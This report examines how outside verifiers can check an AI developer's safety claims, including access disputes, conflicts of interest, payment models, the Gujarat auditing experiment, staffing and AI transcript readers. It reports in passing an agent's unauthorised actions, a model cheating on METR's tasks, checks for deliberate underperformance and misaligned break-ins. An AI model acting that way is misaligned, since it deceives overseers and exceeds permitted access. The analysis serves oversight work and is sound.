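- *A secure enclave.* This is a protected part of a computer that can prove which program it is running and keep the data inside hidden, even from the machine's owner. The verifier loads private scenarios, the developer loads the model, and only the agreed result comes out. Neither party sees the other's material. Both still have to trust the hardware and the program, and running a very large model across many protected chips is difficult.
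- *Split teams.* A small group inside the verifier sees the most sensitive evidence and gives its colleagues only the conclusions they need for the public report. This limits leaks, but those colleagues can no longer check the reasoning, so the small group must include someone capable of challenging it.

A secure room would probably be enough for the 1,200 scenarios. The verifier needs to read and count transcripts, which it can do without learning how the developer trained the model.

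A developer's legal objections to access need to be specific. Privacy law may prevent a developer from handing over customers' conversations, but the developer could remove identifying details, or run the verifier's analysis itself and let the verifier inspect the code. Sharing a lawyer's advice with outsiders can forfeit its legal protection, which is presumably one reason Anthropic withholds privileged documents from METR. But in American law that privilege protects communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts, so a developer can withhold its lawyers' memo about an incident and still provide transcripts of what its agents did.

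### What to conclude when the developer refuses

A verifier can sometimes confirm a claim even when the developer refuses some access, by assuming the worst about whatever it cannot see. Suppose the developer reports 12 unauthorised actions in 1,200 scenarios and withholds the logs of a further 12 runs because they contain a customer's secrets. If the agent misbehaved in all 12, the rate would be 24 in 1,212, or 1.98%, so the verifier can still confirm that the agent meets the 2% ceiling. With 13 withheld runs, the worst case would be 25 in 1,213, or 2.06%, and the verifier could no longer confirm this. With 100, the worst case would be 8.6%.

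This calculation requires knowing how many runs exist. If the developer refuses to disclose that number, the verifier cannot check the claim and should decline to give an opinion on it, as financial auditors do when a client withholds essential records. The verifier should not instead offer a statement such as "we found no errors in the material provided", because many readers will take it as approval.

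How much a refusal should count against the developer depends on why it refused and what it offered instead. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 20% chance that the missing logs would take the agent over the ceiling. If developers with damaging logs refuse 80% of such requests, and developers with harmless ones refuse 30% because they have genuine secrets to protect, a refusal should raise the customer's estimate to 40%. Suppose the verifier then offers to read the logs in a secure room. If 60% of developers with damaging logs would refuse both requests, but only 5% of the others would, a second refusal should raise the estimate to 75%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but they illustrate why a verifier should always propose a safer form of access before drawing an adverse conclusion, and why it should report the developer's answer.

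The verifier should report what access it requested, what it received, the reason for each refusal and which conclusions each refusal affects. The access clauses in the contract should guarantee its right to publish this information. A customer relying on the 2% ceiling can then treat an unconfirmed rate as a failure to meet it, and the developer can decide whether to disclose more to the verifier or lose the sale.

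## Choosing and paying the verifier

A verifier that has all the logs and works in the developer's office may still go easy on the developer. The temptation is greater when the verifier has more to lose by reporting a bad result, which depends on who chose it, who pays it and where its staff hope to work next. A relying party can find out most of this before the work starts.

### What bends a verifier's judgement

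The usual rule is that the fee must not depend on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the proposal behind the AI Assurance Levels, accepts this rule but considers it insufficient, because an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. Suppose the developer of the office agent pays a verifier a flat $200,000 to check the 12 in 1,200, whatever the verifier concludes. The verifier has an 80% chance of getting the same job next year if it confirms the figure, but a 30% chance if it reports that the agent exceeds the ceiling. Even with a flat fee this year, an unfavourable finding therefore costs the verifier an average of $100,000 in next year's fees alone.

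A developer's control over access can influence a verifier as much as payment can. METR doesn't charge developers, yet one of its staff, Rif Saurous, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reports. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan recalls evaluators saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", and asks what they avoid saying as a result. Neither she nor Saurous identified a finding that a verifier had softened, and METR has published unwelcome findings, such as its May 2026 verdict that an Anthropic report did not support its own conclusion. But softened findings are hard for outsiders to detect, so the lack of public examples is only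 weak evidence that verifiers don't soften them.

A developer may also influence which individuals do the work. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that under OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings), OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the outside team and chooses which employees they may speak to. The article was published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI replied, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that assessors can ask to talk to other employees. It is reasonable for a developer to vet people who will see unreleased models for security reasons, but the developer could also use its veto to exclude a team's harshest critic, so the verifier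 should publish how many people the developer rejected and why.

Equity is another source of bias. Many experts on advanced AI own equity in the companies that employed them, and those who left a private company may be unable to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding everyone with such holdings would leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose any they hold.

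Job moves create a similar problem, because verifiers and developers recruit the same people. METR's founder explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, includes a checklist item on whether evaluators work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this misses people who have just left a developer or are about to join one. One METR evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job while METR was assessing the company. A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

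Bak-Coleman goes further and calls such evaluations "clearly captured". His examples establish conflicts of interest but not distorted findings, and he links to METR's own disclosures of the job discussions, so METR did not hide them. Disclosure is still a weak remedy here, because a reader who learns that an evaluator wanted a job at Anthropic cannot tell how much to adjust the result. METR could have taken that person off the assessment. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. Where a long one would exclude too many experts, they would let a recent employee of the developer do a narrow technical task but not lead the audit.

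Conflicts of interest can also make a verifier too harsh. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, it might welcome bad news about a rival. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not expressly prohibit even a competitor from controlling a verifier. The public announcements do not indicate that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

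A shared outlook is the hardest influence to measure. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) adds that METR's founder worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and that its staff also include former Anthropic employees. People with the same background may share assumptions. If everyone involved thinks a simulated office is a realistic test, they may not think to ask the customer whether its own office works that way. The bias could also work against the developer, because METR's mission is to warn the world about loss of control over AI, which may make its staff readier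 to see danger than a typical accountant would be.

### Auditor shopping

A client is *auditor shopping* when it chooses, or threatens to choose, the verifier most likely to report what it wants. Lenient verifiers make this easy, but it can work even when every verifier is honest. Suppose the office agent's true rate is 2.5%, above the customer's 2% ceiling, and a verifier tests it on 1,200 new scenarios. About 15% of the time, chance alone will produce a count of 24 or fewer, which passes. A developer that privately hired five verifiers to each run such a test would have a better than even chance of getting at least one passing report, which it could publish.

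The relying party should ask for a list of every verifier that the developer approached about the claim, including those it dropped or never hired. According to Brundage and colleagues, standard contract terms also help because they prevent a developer from looking for the verifier that will accept the least access or the weakest reporting duties. Most developers currently negotiate each contract separately and keep it confidential.

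### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence that changing these terms changes what auditors report comes from Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants to hire certified auditors. The plants in the study hired private firms, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

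The scheme already had strict safeguards on paper. Each audit team needed four members with specified scientific or engineering degrees, and the regulator had to recertify the team every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate, which would also void its reports for other plants.

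These rules did not produce honest reports. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants outside the reform that disclosed a price paid about $480 on average, but taking and analysing the required samples at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality, so auditors who invented readings had little reason to fear being caught.

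The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under new terms, which had four parts:

- *Assignment*: the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- *Central payment*: auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a common pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
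- *Back-checks*: engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- *Pay for accuracy*: in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants still audited under the old terms, without warning the auditors. About 56% of the colleges' readings met the pollution standard, compared with about 85% of the auditors' readings. Auditors had therefore falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. They also tended to report readings just below the limit. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'.

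The new terms cut the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as compliant by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly one reading in 20.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants with the new terms. Better firms joining the reform cannot explain this difference. Nor can the extra income, because a firm could have spent it on work at any of its plants. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution accurately, and did so more often when the terms rewarded accuracy.

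About six months after the last audits, plants under the new terms also polluted less than those under the old terms, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. A few very high readings at plants under the old terms increase the estimate. Capping them lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings that met the standard hardly changed.

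The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants cleaned up where an honest report would expose them to penalties, which is consistent with the findings in Benin, where clinics that over-reported faced little risk.

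The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each achieved. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker evidence on the effect of paying auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new terms began reporting distinctly higher pollution just as the bonuses started, while those under the old terms did not. But the bonuses started at the same time for every auditor under the new terms, so another change that season could explain the increase.

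The parts also probably depend on one another. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take a higher fee without doing better audits. Back-checks alone would still let auditors win business by being known as lenient, and random assignment alone might leave the fee too low to cover the measurements. A buyer who copies only the cheapest part should therefore not expect an 80% improvement.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control equipment, and produced benefits of about $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade over a longer period, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

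### What carries over to AI

In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported differently under different terms, so a relying party should be less willing to trust a verifier on reputation alone. A verifier that quotes too little to cover the cost of reading the transcripts probably does not plan to read many of them.

The biggest difference is that the colleges could return to the same chimney with the same kind of instrument about ten days later, and any large, systematic gap between their readings and the auditor's would be the auditor's fault. The nearest equivalent for the 12 in 1,200 is to have another organisation re-score some of the same transcripts, and a buyer could link part of the fee to how well the two sets of scores agree. This would penalise carelessness, though it would also reward a verifier for sharing the second organisation's mistakes. A buyer couldn't offer this bonus for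 a judgement such as "the risk is low", because nobody has a correct reading to compare it with.

Gujarat's plants also had less power over their auditors. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Where no law requires a check, an AI developer that turns a verifier away may lose only a sale or some public goodwill. Even a randomly assigned and centrally paid verifier would need to stay on good terms with such a developer. The buyer therefore has to get the developer to promise access before anyone picks the verifier, or assignment will not remove the "soft pressure".

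Assigning verifiers at random is also harder when there are few of them. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked on the plants in Gujarat, but perhaps three verifiers could check a given claim about an advanced AI model. Each would expect to be assigned the same developer again soon. Changing verifiers often would also waste effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work. This probably applies to AI, since METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic took eleven weeks.

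Evidence from other fields supports the general point but offers less guidance on the remedy. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by the economists Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In 2008 New York State reached an agreement under which rating agencies would take payment upfront. That made it harder for a client to withhold the fee after a bad rating, but the client could still take its next bond to another agency.

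Financial audit has relied more on supervision. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States created a body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the country's securities regulator also argued for requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt this. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that making lead auditors sign their findings improved results. AI verifiers could adopt this practice now at little cost.

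There is less field evidence on other ways of paying. Brundage and colleagues describe it as limited, with few exceptions, so they recommend no particular model, although they wanted to see progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

### Five ways to pay

These models can overlap, since one organisation can choose the verifier while another provides the money.

| Model | What it improves | Conflict that remains |
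|---|---|---|
| The developer pays | Money is available quickly | The verifier wants the developer's next contract |
| A common pool pays | No single developer sets the fee | Contributors can threaten to leave, and may still choose their own verifier |
| A public body assigns the verifier | The developer cannot shop | Officials may face political or industry pressure |
| The relying party or an insurer pays | The payer may lose money if the figure is wrong | The payer may want a particular answer too |
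| Philanthropy pays | The verifier needs no fee | Donors may own shares in developers or have strong views about AI |

All five leave the developer in control of access unless a law or contract guarantees it.

Anthropic has used the first model while admitting its weakness. It pays directly for the embedded evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, because it considers the work urgent. This means the evaluators have to judge the company that pays for their work. Anthropic thinks the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term, CNBC reports.

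Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common pool under independent management, with rules on who qualifies as an assessor and which methods they may use. Independent management would also help with competition law, which can be an obstacle when rivals fund something together. The AI Safety Fund, which the nonprofit Meridian Institute initially ran, is a precedent. But pooled money does not stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier if each developer still picks its own. Even if the pool paid the same fee for every job, a verifier would still want developers to send it more jobs.

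*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that the US government create a clearinghouse to accredit auditors, collect fees from the AI industry and assign an auditor to each audit. This would combine central payment with neutral assignment, as Gujarat did. California may try something similar, since an expert panel recommended in November 2026 that the state consider assigning evaluations itself.

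The proposal's main weakness is that paying the fees would be voluntary. A developer with something to hide would have the most reason to stay out, and one that received a damaging report could stop paying. Political influence is also a risk. Garcia and Siegel Singh warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and that partisan influence on them has grown, so they propose that private auditors do the technical work under government oversight. This keeps officials out of individual findings, but whoever controls accreditation could still punish an auditor for unwelcome findings. Publishing the assignment rules and assigning auditors by random draw would make interference easier to spot.

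Having insurers pay the verifier is attractive because an insurer that underestimates the risk may have to pay for the damage. Brundage and colleagues think this gives insurers strong reasons to want accurate figures. The incentive is weaker if the policy excludes the kind of harm the figure measures, or if the insurer badly wants a large developer's business. An insurer might also prefer a figure that exaggerates the risk, since it would justify a higher premium.

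Customers also have mixed incentives. A customer that will run the office agent on its own payroll system wants to know if the 1.0% is wrong. But a manager who has already promised to install the agent may prefer a report that lets the purchase go ahead. Each customer may also decline to pay for the check in the hope that another will, even though all of them would benefit from it.

Philanthropy supports much of the best-known work. METR is funded mainly by donations and accepts nothing from AI companies except free use of their models. It refuses donations made by employees of the leading AI developers or at their direction, and promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove. It received about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

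Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that Anthropic employees gave 32% of the nonprofit's 2025 revenue from their personal holdings, and OpenAI employees gave another 6%. The donations came without conditions, and Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves. The policy allows paid evaluations if Transluce discloses the payment, but Transluce had done none by the policy's last update in November 2026. The policy also bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer. A damaging report on Anthropic could still hurt Transluce's budget if a fall in the company's value left many of those donors with less to give.

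Foundations can have the same conflict. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats, without checking it, the writer Kevin Bass's claim that METR ultimately relies on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder with a stake in Anthropic. Moskovitz has said that a foundation holds all the shares and that he does not personally benefit from them. METR's incomplete public list of supporters names neither of the two grant-makers Bass identifies. The allegation is therefore unproven, but a buyer can reasonably ask any donor-funded verifier whether its main donors hold shares in the developer. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 does not require verifiers to disclose this.

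Donors also decide what gets checked. METR's supporters fund it to study whether people could lose control of advanced AI, and they are unlikely to pay for a recount of one office agent's unauthorised actions. A customer who wants that recount will usually have to pay for it.

### Limits on income from one client

Other professions limit how much of an auditor's income may come from a single client. Brundage and colleagues report that the usual benchmark is 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees, above which a client's business is large enough to threaten the auditor's independence.

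Verifiers of advanced AI would find these limits hard to meet. Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. A verifier that worked only for those six and charged each the same would get 16.7% of its fees from each, which is above the higher limit. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay under 15%, and at least ten to stay within 10%. In practice the fees would be unequal. A verifier that earned $2 million from one developer would need total fees of more than $13 million to keep that developer's share below 15%.

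Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that verifiers could reduce their dependence by working for smaller AI companies or selling other services. However, selling consulting to the developers it checks would make a verifier more dependent on them. Checking hospital software or bank chatbots would be a safer source of income, although it might draw staff away from the skills needed to check advanced models.

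A revenue limit also does not capture dependence that is absent from the accounts. METR takes no fees from developers and would pass, yet Saurous described pressure to keep developers friendly. If the limits covered donations, the 32% Transluce gets from Anthropic employees would be more than twice the higher limit.

### Picking a verifier for the office agent

A customer can borrow from the Gujarat design, though it cannot set up a clearinghouse to check one supplier. It could name three qualified verifiers, ask each about shares, donors, recent jobs and any current job negotiations, and draw one by lot. The developer could object to a name only for a stated reason, such as the verifier's ties to a competitor. Before the draw, the developer would promise the same access to whichever verifier was chosen and deposit a flat fee with a neutral third party. The developer would still pay, but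 it could not choose the verifier, bargain over the price or withhold payment after a bad result.

The customer could hold back part of the fee as a bonus for accuracy and pay it once another organisation has re-scored a sample of the transcripts. The basic fee should cover the work without this bonus, or verifiers will have a reason to skimp on other parts of the job.

A verifier chosen in a single draw by lot still has a conflict of interest if it hopes to win other business from the developer. The customer can reduce that conflict by asking the verifier to take no other work from the developer for a year or two. Because there are so few developers to work for, verifiers may refuse or ask for a higher fee to cover the lost business, and the customer then has to decide how much the added independence is worth. If several large customers used the same list and the same draw, each verifier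 could expect a steady share of the work without having to please the developer, and would lose less by accepting the restriction.

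## Judging whether the verifier has enough people, skill and time

An honest verifier drawn by lot and paid a flat fee can still miss an error because it has too few staff, runs out of time, or has nobody who knows where to look. The table lists what a verifier needs to check the office agent's reported figure of 12 in 1,200.

| Capacity | What the work involves | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
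| Test engineering | Rebuilding the harness and finding scenarios that are broken or easy to cheat | Repeating the developer's bugs |
| Statistics | Setting sample sizes and deciding how far a re-run may differ from 12 | Treating chance as an error, or the reverse |
| Security | Recognising a misused password in a transcript, and protecting the developer's files | Missing a subtle break-in, or leaking evidence |
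| Domain experts | Judging whether an action in, say, payroll needed permission | Accepting the developer's view of what counts |
| Computing budget | Running the scenarios again | Re-running too few to learn anything |
| Log-reading tools | Finding the passages that matter in 1,200 transcripts | Reading only the short or easy ones |
| Days | Asking follow-up questions and waiting for answers | Reporting whatever is ready at the deadline |

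A verifier needs skill in test engineering, which is easy to underrate. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. OpenAI had supplied the final model, a second version with fewer restrictions and the full written reasoning. But METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. Counting the cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures robust. Extra reviewers could not have fixed the estimate, because METR lacked enough long tasks that the model could not cheat on.

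Reading the transcripts takes far more time than running the scenarios. At the 500,000 tokens per scenario assumed earlier, one transcript is roughly 375,000 words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 25 hours for one transcript and 3,750 eight-hour days for all 1,200. Much of that text is file contents and program output that a reader can skip, but even a tenth of it would take 375 days. Running all the scenarios again would cost only $6,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Computing becomes expensive when the claim is about the most a model can do. At the 100 million tokens per attempt that AISI allowed in its simulated networks, 1,200 attempts would cost $1.2 million.

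### Who is available

METR, the best-known independent evaluator, had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, CNBC reports. Its funding has grown faster than its staff. On 14 August it announced roughly $71 million in funding commitments, which are meant to pay for work on autonomous capabilities, monitoring systems, risk assessments and incident investigations, among other things.

Apollo Research says in *About Apollo* that it tested models for all the major developers in 2025. One of its job advertisements promised new engineers an evaluation campaign "every couple of weeks", which leaves little time for a long recount. When it announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, it cited fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations (Apollo Research, 2026).

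Transluce's advertised salary for one engineer to measure and shape model behaviour, $310,000 to $500,000, shows what a skilled person costs. In a funding appeal, Transluce planned to spend about 60% of the money on expanding its research, including hiring engineers and increasing its computing budget tenfold, and only 15% on evaluating new models and risks of acute public concern.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) opened in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy research chief. It advocates independent audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). This advocacy may lead to better standards, but it does not supply many reviewers.

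The supply of commercial evaluators is growing too. CNBC reports that Vals AI, which builds tests of how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. A customer is more likely to be able to hire a firm like this than METR, whose donors fund it to do other work.

The largest public body is Britain's AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for it, though HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the period this covers. AISI spreads these resources across cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, human influence and several other fields. It works for governments, so a customer who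 doubts a reported 1.0% cannot commission it to check the figure.

The American counterpart is much weaker. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, which prompted questions from Congress in August.

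Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI now has an informal but direct connection to the White House, and that its staff were recently asked to report to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think the move could bring CAISSI more attention and money. For now, the halt in publication matters more to outside parties that rely on CAISSI's findings, because they cannot use unpublished results.

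At Transluce's advertised salaries, $10 million would pay for between 20 and 32 engineers, with nothing left for computing. Government pay is lower, but that makes recruitment harder, as the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a House hearing in July. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give the centre $20 million a year, thinks it needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He proposed that sum in an amendment, which he withdrew because nobody yet knew the right figure.

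### The number of models to check

Anthropic and OpenAI introduced at least 13 models between January and early December 2026, or about one every 26 days, counting pairs such as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 once. Anthropic introduced Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2. The count excludes models from Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers.

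Outside reviews take longer than that. Anthropic dated its sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 to 11 February, and METR published its review 29 days later, on 12 March. METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It published the first review on 20 October and the second on 5 November, only four days before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2.

METR's answer is to examine companies periodically instead of examining each release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this approach much more promising for risks from misalignment. Periodic review is also easier to schedule, but it does not help a customer who needs to know whether last week's update changed the 1.0%.

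### Forty claims and six reviewers

Suppose a developer makes 40 safety claims about a new model, and checking each one properly takes 15 person-days, or 600 in total. Six reviewers working for 60 working days supply 360. They can either leave two-fifths of the work undone or check every claim less thoroughly, at nine person-days each. Checking every claim properly would take ten reviewers over the same 60 days, or six reviewers over 100 working days.

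Fifteen days is a reasonable assumption for a narrow claim. One METR employee spent three weeks, about 15 working days, testing some of Anthropic's monitoring systems. But 15 days is far too low for a broad claim. METR's assessment of how fast research was accelerating at Anthropic addressed essentially one question and took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks, or about 138 person-days. If meetings, security checks and waiting for documents take up a quarter of the reviewers' days, 270 remain, enough for 18 of the 40 claims at 15 days each.

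A team that picks 24 claims at random and checks them fully will probably miss some that matter. If six of the 40 could conceal a severe danger, the chance that a random 24 include all six is only about 3.5%. Sorting the claims by risk first gives a better use of the same time:

| Claims | Days each | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 that could conceal severe harm or reverse the decision to release | 25 | 150 |
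| 14 that customers rely on in ordinary use | 10 | 140 |
| 2 drawn by lot from the remaining 20 | 15 | 30 |
| 18 others, checked on paper only | 2 | 36 |
| Total | | 356 |

Drawing two claims by lot discourages the developer from being careless with claims it expects to be checked lightly. The draw should therefore happen after the developer has submitted its evidence for all 40 claims. The verifier's report also has to list the 18 paper checks separately, or readers will assume all 40 claims received the same scrutiny.

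Prioritising is risky because the team must rank the claims before it has seen the evidence, and the worst problem may be one that no claim mentions. Anthropic's pre-release auditing gave no warning of the misalignment behind its 2026 break-ins, so a team that spent all 360 days on Anthropic's claims could have missed it too. A buyer worried about unknown dangers should reserve time for reviewers to follow their own leads, even if that means dropping some of the 14 ordinary claims.

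At the rate in the example, checking 40 claims for each of the 13 models would take 7,800 person-days, or a year's full-time work for about 35 people at 220 working days each. METR's whole staff is not much larger, and it includes people in operations and policy. The total could be lower because many claims would carry over from one version to the next, but someone would still have to establish which ones had changed.

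### The argument over six people at Anthropic

The example has six reviewers, the same as the number of METR employees to whom Anthropic gave near-employee access in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the step but told Global Security Mag that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case because those banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

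He also argues that verifiers with the same access as employees would have as much to read as employees do. Six people who had to read internal reviews, training documents, incident reports and test results, and also design their own tests, would spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. In security audits of large organisations, he has seen two auditors find real problems in the areas they reached and leave the rest unexamined.

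Other security specialists were more positive. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for, and Darin Fredde of Ridge Security thought outsiders who can see how a company reached its answers are more likely to notice what it overlooked. Krell calls the arrangement a pilot, and a pilot doesn't have to cover everything. It can show what a larger team would need to know, such as which records are useful, how long requests take and where staff are reluctant to talk.

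Small teams have produced important findings. Two METR employees and a contractor carried out the Hugging Face investigation. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, which uses six evaluators for four months. If they work full-time, that is about 520 person-days, enough to check roughly 35 narrow claims or four questions as broad as METR's on research speed.

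Krell's objection therefore holds for a full audit but not for a limited set of questions. Six people can examine a handful of serious risks well, but that is not enough to conclude that the company as a whole is safe. A relying party should reject any summary of their work that implies it is.

### Ways to add capacity

Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow rapidly. They recommend subcontracting or forming a consortium when one organisation lacks the necessary range of expertise. For the office agent, an evaluation group could examine the harness, an accounting firm the records and a payroll specialist the disputed actions. This arrangement requires coordination and gives more people access to secrets. Even within one organisation, secrecy makes staff hard to share. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the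 strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename, so a colleague with spare time cannot simply step in to help.

Accounting and security firms can supply people sooner than anyone else. Accountants know how to trace a figure back through records and select a sample, and security testers know how intruders move through a network, but neither skill enables them to determine whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. Large firms may also sell other services to the developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic, so using their staff may add conflicts of interest.

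Training new verifiers avoids some of those conflicts but takes much longer. Kratsios wants CAISSI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", which would bring in current expertise. But when each person left, the centre would lose what they had learned, quite possibly to a developer.

Sharing testing software costs less than having each verifier build its own. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running tests at large scale, and its intended users include at least one government unit. AISI gives away its testing tool, Inspect. However, a bug in a widely used tool could give different verifiers the same wrong answer, and their agreement would then look like confirmation.

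#### AI tools that read logs

A verifier can save the most effort by using AI to read transcripts, because reading is the largest part of the work. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, AI review of the model's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Transluce's tool Docent turns a vague description of a behaviour into a concrete scoring guide (Schwettmann, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, 2025). A verifier could use such a guide to search all 1,200 transcripts for that behaviour.

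Suppose 30 of the 1,200 runs contain unauthorised actions, and an AI reader catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless runs. It flags 27 bad runs and about 23 harmless ones. People then read those 50, plus 100 drawn at random from the runs the AI passed. At an hour each, with the tool pointing to the relevant passages, this takes about 19 person-days instead of thousands.

The human sample can expose an AI reader that misses many violations, but it is unlikely to find the last few. Three of the 1,150 runs that the AI passed are bad, and 100 random checks have only about a 24% chance of finding even one. If the AI had missed half of the 30 bad runs, that chance would be about 74%. A verifier should therefore also plant transcripts with known violations among the real ones and report how many the AI catches.

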